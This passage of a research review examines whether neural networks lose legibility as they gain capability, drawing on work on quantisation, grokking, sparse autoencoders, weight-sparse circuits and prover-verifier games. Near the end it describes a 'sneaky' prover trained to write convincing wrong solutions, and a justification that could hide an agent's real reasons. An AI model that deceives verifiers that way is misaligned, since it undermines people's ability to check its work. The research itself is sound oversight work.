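Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ZipServ* that the exponents in language models with 8 to 32 billion weights are very predictable, because most weights are of similar size. The seven most common exponents covered over 95% of the weights. The exponent field carries only 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information, so an efficient code needs about 10.6 bits for a 16-bit weight. ZipServ shrinks models by up to 30% without changing the unpacked weights. It unpacks them a piece at a time inside the processor, which makes the models run 1.22 times faster on average than on a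 leading system without compression. Developers with limited hardware therefore have a reason to remove this redundancy, as the weaker form of the noise argument predicts.

The redundancy comes mainly from the number format. Removing it leaves the signs and digits of the weights, which are close to incompressible by simple statistics, according to *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025). About half of every weight therefore looks random. But many of these bits have very little effect, like the spare bits in the genome of a simple form, so their apparent randomness supports the noise argument less than it first seems to.

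Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, compared the more and less important bits of the weights in five image classifiers. With each weight written as a 16-bit binary number, the first five bits showed some structure, while the rest looked random. When the researchers rounded the weights, accuracy hardly dropped until only about four to six bits were left, so the networks could do without most of the random-looking bits. Some of those bits are probably left over from the random weights at the start of training.

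Language models can lose more. Fan and colleagues cite one case in which rounding to four bits reduced a model's score on a programming test from 56.0% to 36.2%, and another in which even eight-bit rounding caused losses of up to 11.1% on questions about long texts. *Physics of Language Models* found that eight-bit rounding did not reduce the number of facts a model could store, but four-bit rounding reduced its capacity from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. The damage may also be easy to miss, because small, heavily rounded models still use rare words that they can no longer define, according to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026).

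A network may tolerate rounding even if the discarded bits carried information. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) rounded the weights of trained and random language models to four bits. The weights changed by similar amounts in both, but much less error built up in the trained models, because the error that each layer added tended to oppose the error already present. When the researchers blocked this effect, the final error rose sharply. A trained network therefore partly corrects its own errors, which is itself a kind of redundancy.

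### Training data and rounding

If longer training packs more into each weight, then rounding should harm models more the longer they have trained. Two papers found this pattern. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) tested Pythia language models saved at different stages of training, up to 206 billion tokens. The harm from rounding grew roughly as the number of tokens to the power 0.53, so training on ten times as many tokens led to about 3.4 times as much harm. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that the harm depended approximately on the number of training tokens per weight, and suggested that models compress more information into their weights as they see more data.

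Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, 2025) attribute most of this pattern to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the harm from rounding rose early on, stayed fairly constant for around ten trillion tokens, then jumped when the learning rate fell. They also trained their own models, each with 160 million weights, on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate had fallen, rounding harmed them all about equally, despite the tenfold difference in data.

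Better models aren't always more fragile. Supporters of the noise argument could reply that lowering the learning rate also improves a model, so the two may still be linked, but some learning-rate settings produced models that were both better and less sensitive to rounding. In the OLMo 2 family, averaging the weights of several versions of a model produced one that lost less performance from rounding than any of them did. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think the difference comes from how sharply performance changes when the weights change slightly. If so, the harm from rounding is a poor measure of how much information the weights hold.

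### Networks that get simpler as they learn

Some networks become more compressible as they improve. The clearest examples come from grokking, in which a network quickly memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right too.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to do arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 112. For addition, they trained the network on the answers to 20% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Storing those answers in a table would take about 17,400 bits, but a one-line program can calculate them.

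To measure a network's complexity, the researchers simplified it as far as they could without changing its performance on the training examples by more than a set amount:

1. Replace each matrix of weights with a simpler one that needs fewer numbers to describe.
2. Round the remaining numbers.
3. Compress the result with bzip2, a tool similar to gzip, and record the size of the file.
4. Repeat with different amounts of simplification, and keep the smallest file whose network still performs well enough.

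Complexity rose while the network was memorising and fell as it learned the general rule. The bzip2-compressed size of the original weights stayed almost constant, because leftover randomness made up most of the file. A large change in what a network has learned can therefore have little effect on the size of its compressed weight file.

Complexity fell only in networks trained with regularisation, which is any change to training that discourages complicated solutions. Without it, the networks stayed complex and never learned the rule. DeMoss and colleagues also designed a regulariser that directly penalised one part of what they were measuring, so the penalty itself caused some of the fall in the networks that used it. The networks in the study were small but still had far more capacity than the task required, so the results can't show what happens when memory is scarce.

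Bakhtiarifard and colleagues (2026) found similar changes in larger models. They rounded the weights, cut the resulting bits into four-by-four blocks and looked up how often small, randomly chosen programs produce each block. They counted blocks that these programs produce often as simple. By this measure, 100 trained image models with up to 100 million weights were simpler than random ones, especially in their most important bits. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, became simpler during training, even after its performance levelled off. One small network became more complex again when it started to memorise its training examples and do worse on new ones. The method detects only small, local patterns, so it could miss most of the structure in a large network.

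A drop in measured complexity is weak evidence that a network has found a rule. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which networks whose weights could take only two values learned to recognise handwritten digits. In the largest networks, complexity and the number of errors fell together, with a correlation of 0.91. But when the researchers used random images with random labels, the correlation was still between 0.72 and 0.77, although there was nothing to learn except the individual examples. To find out whether a network has learned a rule, researchers have to look inside it, and they have done this in most detail for modular addition.

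### Addition by going round a circle

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network that had grokked modular addition computed its answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the method to adding hours on a clock face. The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Sums that go past the top of the circle wrap around, as modular addition requires.

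Suppose the network adds the numbers 0 to 58, wrapping back to 0 after 58. There are 59 numbers, so 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11. If the numbers are evenly spaced in order around one circle, neighbours are about 6.1 degrees apart. The network scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer, 11, scores 1, but 12 scores 0.994, which is too close to separate the two reliably.

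The network solves this by using several circles at once, with a different step on each. On a circle with frequency k, neighbouring numbers are k steps apart instead of one. The total score for an answer c is

cos(2πk₁(a + b − c)/59) + cos(2πk₂(a + b − c)/59) + …

with one term for each circle. With frequencies of 5, 17 and 24, for example, the right answer scores 3, while 12 scores about −0.2 and no wrong answer scores above 2.3. Wrong answers that are close on one circle are usually far away on another. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the networks that Nanda studied used between three and eight frequencies.

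This explanation is short, and removing the relevant parts of the network had the predicted effects. But researchers still disagree about how the network combines the two numbers. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a second method, which they called the pizza, in contrast to Nanda's clock. The clock adds the two angles, while the pizza takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The direction of the midpoint also depends on the sum. If the points are on opposite sides, such as 3 and 9 on a clock face, the midpoint is the centre and has no direction, so the network has to rely on its other circles. Zhong and colleagues thought that a network's design determined which method it learned.

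Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that clock and pizza networks do the same thing. They downloaded one of Zhong's clock networks and looked at all the neurons for one frequency together. These neurons formed the same flat disc as in a pizza network, and they responded most strongly when the two input numbers were similar, which was thought to be distinctive of pizza networks. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

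*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) complicates this conclusion. It applied one of Zhong's tests to new networks that add modulo 31. Zhong's clock network had scored 0.85 and the pizza network 0.17, while all the new networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990, so by this measure they are clearly clocks. The paper also shows that a less specific test can easily mislead. The clock and pizza formulas each account for 81% of the variation in the outputs of an artificial version of the other, so a researcher who tried only one formula might have thought it was largely correct.

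McCracken and colleagues describe a more general method that covers both. Each neuron responds to a group of neighboring possible answers on its circle, and the network picks the answer that belongs to the right group on every circle. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. The theory fitted networks of several designs with up to four layers.

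The best-studied circuit in interpretability research is legible, although one step is still in dispute. That dispute has lasted more than three years, even though the network does only one task and researchers knew in advance what it was. The network is both more compressible and more legible after grokking. Before grokking, it was closer to a list of memorised answers, which needed a longer description and contained no rule to find.

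### What the tools account for in large models

In large models, researchers commonly start by looking for the features that share neurons. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's activity by adding up a few features from a long list. For the two neurons that represent tyres, penguins and chess, a successful autoencoder would recover the three pairs of activity levels in the table.

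Sparse autoencoders can work well on a small model. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applied them to a network with 2.23 million weights that predicts diagnoses from medical histories. On average, 15 to 21 features were enough to rebuild one layer's activity at each point in a history. When the rebuilt activity replaced the original, the network's top prediction stayed the same about 98% of the time. But this percentage only measures how well the features can stand in for that layer's activity. To explain the network, someone would still have to work out what the 7,712 features mean and how later layers use them.

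An autoencoder's high score on a larger model can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined ten models and found that a single direction can account for much of the variation in their activity. An autoencoder easily rebuilds that direction, which raises its overall score even if it does badly on everything else. Suppose the direction accounts for 90% of the variation and the autoencoder misses only 5% of the total. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the other 10%, so the autoencoder has missed about half of what remains. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studied a model with 1.7 billion weights, adds that even an accurate score for activity does not measure how much the errors change the model's behaviour.

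These results do not show whether coverage falls as models grow. The medical network and the language models differ in data and design as well as size, and researchers studied them with different autoencoders and scores. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them "risks widening" with scale, but this is a concern about the future rather than a measured trend. A better test would use one family of models that differ only in size, with the same kind of autoencoder and a score that leaves out the dominant direction. Researchers could test the effect of capability separately by repeating the measurement on one model at different stages of training, as they have already done for rounding.

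Even if coverage did fall, the tools might be the cause. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that letting the dominant direction bypass the autoencoder reduced the error in the rest of the activity by 33.9% in one model with 7 billion weights. At least a third of what had seemed inexplicable there therefore came from the tool. In the other models tested, the error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%, and a substantial part of the activity remained unexplained in all of them.

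Some of the remainder may have a structure that sparse autoencoders are badly suited to finding. These autoencoders represent data as separate features, each present to some degree, while the addition network stores a number as a position on a circle. An autoencoder might split that circle into dozens of features, one for each short arc. Each feature would be accurate, but someone reading them as a list could easily miss that they form a circle, and so miss how the network adds.

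Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the tools on networks whose contents they already know. People and AI models can now write weights directly, so someone could build a network with known features, pack them more and more tightly into the same number of neurons, and check how many an autoencoder recovers. Missing a feature that the network still used correctly would be a failure of the autoencoder. If the autoencoder found nearly all the features even when they were tightly packed, the unexplained activity in real models would be more likely to reflect something about the models themselves.

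## Experiments that exchange capability for legibility

Researchers can also train a network under a restriction meant to make it legible, then measure how much capability it loses. This tests the noise argument's claim that an agent loses capability for every bit it does not use. In the most detailed experiment so far, removing nearly all of the networks' connections made them more legible but much less capable.

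### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

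A neuron in such a network can connect to only a few others. Spreading one concept across many neurons uses up scarce connections, so training tends to keep each concept in one place. The researchers also let only about a quarter of the units be active at once.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the two need different commands. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it:

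1. Give every node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, an on-off switch.
2. Freeze the nodes that are off at their average activity over the training text.
3. Adjust the switches to keep as few nodes as possible while still doing the task well. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
4. Count the edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

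The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit for a task badly damaged performance on that task.

### How a network closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one and copies "values" from the positions that match best. The circuit works like this:

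1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value to the end of the string. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

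The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, and this task uses nine. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand. The one that tracks a variable's type has 100 edges connecting it to the rest of the network, and the one that counts brackets has 283, plus 1,217 more for components left out of their description. Each circuit took about a day of work, and they had chosen all three because they looked simple.

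The bracket circuit is still the best evidence of legibility, because it led to correct predictions. The circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It does this by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. The researchers therefore expected the model to treat a long nested list as a flat one, and it did. It also treated a flat list as nested when they put unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the finding from the sparse network also applied to networks the researchers could not read.

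### What legibility costs

For a given model size, these models have a capability-legibility frontier, which is the best legibility attainable at each level of capability. Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well a model predicted code, and legibility by how small its circuits were on average. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a larger network did better on both measures.

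The larger network has the same number of connections but more places to put them, so each neuron has fewer connections. It also contains more information, because specifying the positions of a million nonzero weights takes about 8 million bits if there are 100 million places and about 11 million bits if there are a billion. The network with more information was therefore more legible here, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that complexity alone makes a program unreadable.

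Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, whereas in the grokking experiments it eventually made a network both more accurate and simpler.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3 had thousands of times as many. They conclude that these sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, so nobody will be able to train a leading model this way. A later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the extra computation "a terrible cost".

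Sparse networks are inefficient partly because of how today's chips are designed. Nvidia's H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so the fast units would spend most of their time multiplying by zero. A chip designed for sparse networks would do better, but it would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, and Gao and colleagues argue that it still could not match a chip designed for dense networks.

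A sparse network can in principle be stored in much less memory than a dense one. A network with places for a billion 16-bit weights, of which only a million are nonzero, would fit in about 3.4 megabytes as a list of positions and values, while a dense network of the same size needs 2 gigabytes. During training, however, the method needs memory for all billion places, because it keeps full-sized sets of the gradients used to adjust the weights and the running averages used to smooth those gradients.

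On current hardware, this experiment supports one step of the noise argument. A zero weight takes up memory and computing time that a useful weight could have used, so a developer who wanted the most capable network for a fixed chip would replace the zeros with useful weights, which would make the network harder to read. But this step depends on which parts of a network use up hardware resources. In the evolution experiments that penalized connections, selection favoured networks with fewer of them, and those networks also performed better. The circuits also differ in size by a factor of about 16, which is far too little to turn readable code into noise.

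### Small circuits that mislead

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and it can be a poor one, because a small circuit is useful only if the full network works the same way.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on English short stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, deciding whether a sentence should end with a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

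Drori then tried a nonsense task in which the network had to continue a sentence about a named person with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. There was no reason for the network to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "she" and "he", took about ten nodes. A commenter who works on a related method explained that the nonsense circuit can exist because a search in a large network can pick out nodes whose effects cancel and switch off exactly the combination that leaves the desired answer.

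Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In every example used for the search, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full network was right 81% of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. But many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that got nearly all the same-gender cases wrong, so someone could understand that circuit perfectly and still predict the network's answer incorrectly.

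Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Most of these circuits were also found by setting the unwanted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Zeroing gives smaller circuits, but they may be less faithful. When the unwanted nodes were frozen at their averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The bracket result is more secure because Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists also caused errors in the full network.

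### Rules for individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks at all. They took single weights and asked whether a short rule could state when each one matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a large text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model to write about 100 short Python rules describing those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".
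3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the damage disappears. Call this share the recovery.
4. Restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, and call the share that disappears the inverse.

A rule's score is the smaller of its recovery and one minus its inverse. A rule with 90% recovery and a 20% inverse scores 0.8. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that applies everywhere would recover everything without explaining anything. The researchers then tested the best rule for each weight on new text. The strictest test required a reliably high average across ten new samples.

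| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. Drori's two models trained on short stories give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. One may still be less capable than the other, since sparsity at a fixed size usually reduces capability.

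A larger share of nonzero weights is legible in the sparse model than in the dense one, but the sparse model probably has fewer legible weights in total because about 98% of its weights are zero. If the sampled rates hold throughout, every million weight positions in the sparse model contain about 20,000 nonzero weights, of which about 1,900 have a reliable rule and 18,000 do not. A million positions in the dense model contain about 15,000 weights with a reliable rule and 985,000 without one. Sparse training therefore helps a reader mainly by removing weights that have no reliable rule.

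Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear purpose that the rules could not express. The rules mostly depended on one token or its immediate neighbours, so they could not describe a weight that matters only inside an open string. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the four networks always ranked in the same order.

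A rule that passes the test describes when a weight matters but not what the weight does, though it can still correct a vague description. For example, the rules for the nine weights into one neuron in the Python model separated one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The neuron had seemed simply to detect digits, but it had several more specific functions.

### Architectures with labelled parts

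Other researchers have reported losing much less capability when they made only part of the network legible. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with 8 billion weights. The model has a module with more than 33,000 labelled concepts just before the layer that scores possible words. Each word's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the labelled concepts, from unlabelled concepts that the model formed in training, and from a remainder.

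To measure how the module affects performance, the company trained models with and without it, using amounts of computation that spanned a thousandfold range. It found a small penalty that stayed fixed as the models grew. The module takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of Steerling-8B, because the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the network grows. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized models that used two to 16 times as much computation. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with and without the module, because the other models also differ in their data and training methods.

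All four of the company's measures of interpretability improved with scale, but this is weaker evidence against the noise argument than it seems, because the measures test whether the module works as designed. One of them is the share of a word's score that passes through the module, ignoring signs. If a score of 10 consists of 6 from labelled concepts, 3 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the remainder, this measure is 90%, although labelled concepts account for only 60%. The small, fixed loss of capability also makes only the network's last step legible. A reader can see that a concept made a word more likely, and can raise or lower that concept to change the output, but cannot see how the ordinary dense transformer beneath the module computed that the concept applied.

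Restricting the rest of the network need not greatly reduce capability. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention layers with a set of learned vectors called prototypes, some of which came to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman". The computation required by the new layers grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas that of ordinary attention grows with the square of the length. They report that the model scales well compared with standard designs.

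Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, goes further and argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how models are designed. Barbiero derives rules for building interpretable models from a set of premises about what interpretability is, and reports language models that match equivalent opaque ones. This result is compatible with the large loss of capability from sparse weights because the two use different definitions of interpretability, and a network can satisfy Barbiero's premises without having small circuits. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have tested most such designs only at small or moderate scale, and leaves open when these restrictions help or hurt.

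### Explaining a network without replacing it

A developer may be able to run an efficient dense network and use a larger, slower, but more legible sparse network to explain it. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into that of the other. In the sparse network, they found the signal for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense network's activity. The dense network then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect, and the results are preliminary.

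Training sparse models takes so much extra computation that Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead aim to extract circuits directly from dense ones. Dense networks may also be less tangled than they appear. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made of features from sparse autoencoders. Some of the tangle may also consist of interference weights, examined in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which appear to link features but are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. These weights are a side effect of saving space by passing many features through a small number of shared dimensions, and a reader who could identify them could ignore them.

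Once the explanation is separate from the program, it has its own length. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a friend a record of a network's activity, and prefer the autoencoder that makes the message shortest for a given accuracy. If L features are active at once, out of a dictionary of D, and the strength of each takes B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

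L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

For one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, a typical autoencoder has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at once. Listing the active features and their strengths, with seven bits for each strength, takes about 1,405 bits. Sending the activity of the layer's 768 units directly, also at seven bits each, takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one entry would be active at a time, but its number alone would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case because it multiplies the bits for the entry's number by the bits for its strength instead of adding them.) The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, which reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activity, while the other two methods lose nothing.

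The dictionary has far more entries than the layer has units, so the full explanation is larger than what it explains. Writing out the dictionary at the same seven bits per number would take about 134 million bits, and it would start to save space only after about 34,000 tokens. GPT-2 doesn't need the dictionary, because superposition keeps the program short by packing the features into 768 numbers. Unpacking them shortens the explanation of what the program does on each token, because a reader then has to follow only 65 separate features instead of 768 mixed ones.

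Counting bits can also prevent an explanation from becoming too sparse. When Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders for images of handwritten digits, the autoencoder that produced the shortest messages had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders memorised whole digits, while denser ones used small fragments that were harder to interpret. The researchers also require that a reader can understand each feature separately and add the explanations together.

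### Dividing the weights into simple parts

Autoencoders describe a network's activity, but the weights determine what it computes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes methods that divide the weights into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, the network should use as few of them as possible for each input, and each part should be simple.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stronger version to a language model with 67 million weights. Each part measures how strongly its input matches one pattern and adds one fixed pattern to its output in proportion to the match. About 10,000 parts were enough to represent the model's 24 main weight matrices, and the model needed about 205 of them, or 2%, at each position in a text.

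The full description is not much shorter than the model, although the explanation of any one prediction becomes short. The 24 matrices contain about 28 million weights. Describing each part takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so describing 10,000 parts takes between 15 and 38 million.

Short accounts are easy to fake, however. Someone could invent a separate part for each training example that reproduces the model's output on that example. Each prediction would then need only one part, but the result would be a lookup table that had nothing to do with how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the parts a prediction does not need can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the result. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combination that changes the result most. This also guards against the cancelling effects that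 made the results of Drori's search misleading.

The parts only partly passed this test. Removing those that the method classed as unnecessary raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The adversary was also much more effective when it searched for longer. The difference between the original and altered predictions, on a standard scale, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. Some combinations of parts classed as unnecessary therefore matter a great deal. The researchers do not want perfect resistance, because an adversary can also exploit random interference that almost never matters in practice, but they do not know how much resistance is enough.

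They also accept that the number of parts a model uses is only a proxy for how complicated its computation is. Their diagrams show which parts influence others, but nobody can calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. Their announcement, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, nevertheless describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Testing that claim will require a much larger model, since this one has less than a hundredth as many weights as Steerling-8B.

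### When a shorter description is harder to understand

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a general theory of these methods. They start from the usual definition of description length, the bits in an explanation plus the bits needed to correct its errors. A short but badly wrong explanation has no advantage, because correcting it takes many bits. In practice, they propose limiting the errors and then looking for the simplest explanation within that limit. The limit applies to every part of the explanation as well as to the whole. A reader must be able to reconstruct roughly what each component does, so labelling a component "a mathematical function" is not enough.

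They then divide the length of an explanation into two parts. Representation complexity is the length needed to describe the components and how they connect. Interpretation complexity is the length needed to relate those components to concepts the reader already has. Restructuring a model without changing its behaviour can reduce the first and increase the second. If it shortens the first by 1,000 bits but lengthens the second by 1,500, the explanation becomes 500 bits longer. Massalin's sign program, which is shorter than the compiler's version but harder to follow, is a small example.

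This condition, which they call the parsimony criterion, accounts for the difference between shortening a program and shortening an explanation. A person interpreting a program has to work out what every component does, but a processor can run it without doing so. Optimising a program to save memory therefore doesn't necessarily keep it easy to interpret. Reusing one component for two purposes saves memory, but the person then has to learn both purposes and when each applies.

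Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always improves an explanation if the code used to measure length gives shorter descriptions to structures that are easier to interpret. Such a code might favour sparse connections or clear hierarchies. Using it reflects explanatory optimism, but the proof holds even if that principle is false. If a model has no structure of the favoured kind, the search for a shorter description will fail. Somebody still has to choose the code, and testing whether it favours structures that people find easier to interpret will take experiments with human readers.

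## Reasoning, proofs and source code written under pressure to perform

AI systems also write step-by-step reasoning, mathematical proofs and source code that people can read. Developers often train them to get results with this text, so researchers can check whether it becomes harder to follow as the results improve. Reasoning text is the closest parallel to the noise argument, because every token takes computing time and a model with a fixed budget could gain by packing more into each one.

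Clear text does not make a model's code legible, however, because the text is an output. A model could write excellent proofs even if nobody could read its weights. Models also learn to write from text written by people, so their writing starts out legible for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

### Solutions that a small model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve school maths problems. They call a solution legible if a reader can check it and notice any mistakes. Legibility in this sense is narrower than being able to explain how the model works.

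The researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably check solutions from before this training, but were slower and less accurate with those from later on. They had the most trouble with problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

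This resembles the drift that the noise argument predicts, but the text was becoming longer and more repetitive. The added length did not hurt the model until its solutions reached the maximum allowed, when its accuracy dropped sharply. The experiment shows that text can become unreadable when nobody rewards clarity, but not that efficient text is unreadable.

To keep the solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game:

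1. Train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

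Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and contractors checked the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's. The prover solved many more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the figures as 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

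The size of the verifier also mattered. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover did well but its solutions were again hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these failures. If the pattern is real, a text that satisfies a strong AI reader may be of little use to a person. That would be a problem for anyone who hopes to understand capable systems by having equally capable assistants read them.

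### Separating the answer from its justification

Kirchner and colleagues thought that their result might overstate how much performance a model loses by writing legibly, because their model had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn that reasoning into a clear argument.

Kim and Lee tested a version of this with much smaller models. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite each solution so that a verifier could check it without changing the final answer. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test problems, so almost no accuracy was lost:

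| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in the earlier method | 22.3% |

Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single prover may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its proof. They saw the translator's text become shorter and more structured over the rounds but did not test whether people found it easier to check.

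This supports the idea that an efficient program and its explanation can be separate. But the translator only has to preserve the answer, so it may give an argument that the solver never used. Such an argument is good enough for checking a sum, but it would not help someone who wanted to know why an agent chose a particular plan, since a convincing justification could hide the real reason.

### Whether reasoning text becomes unreadable

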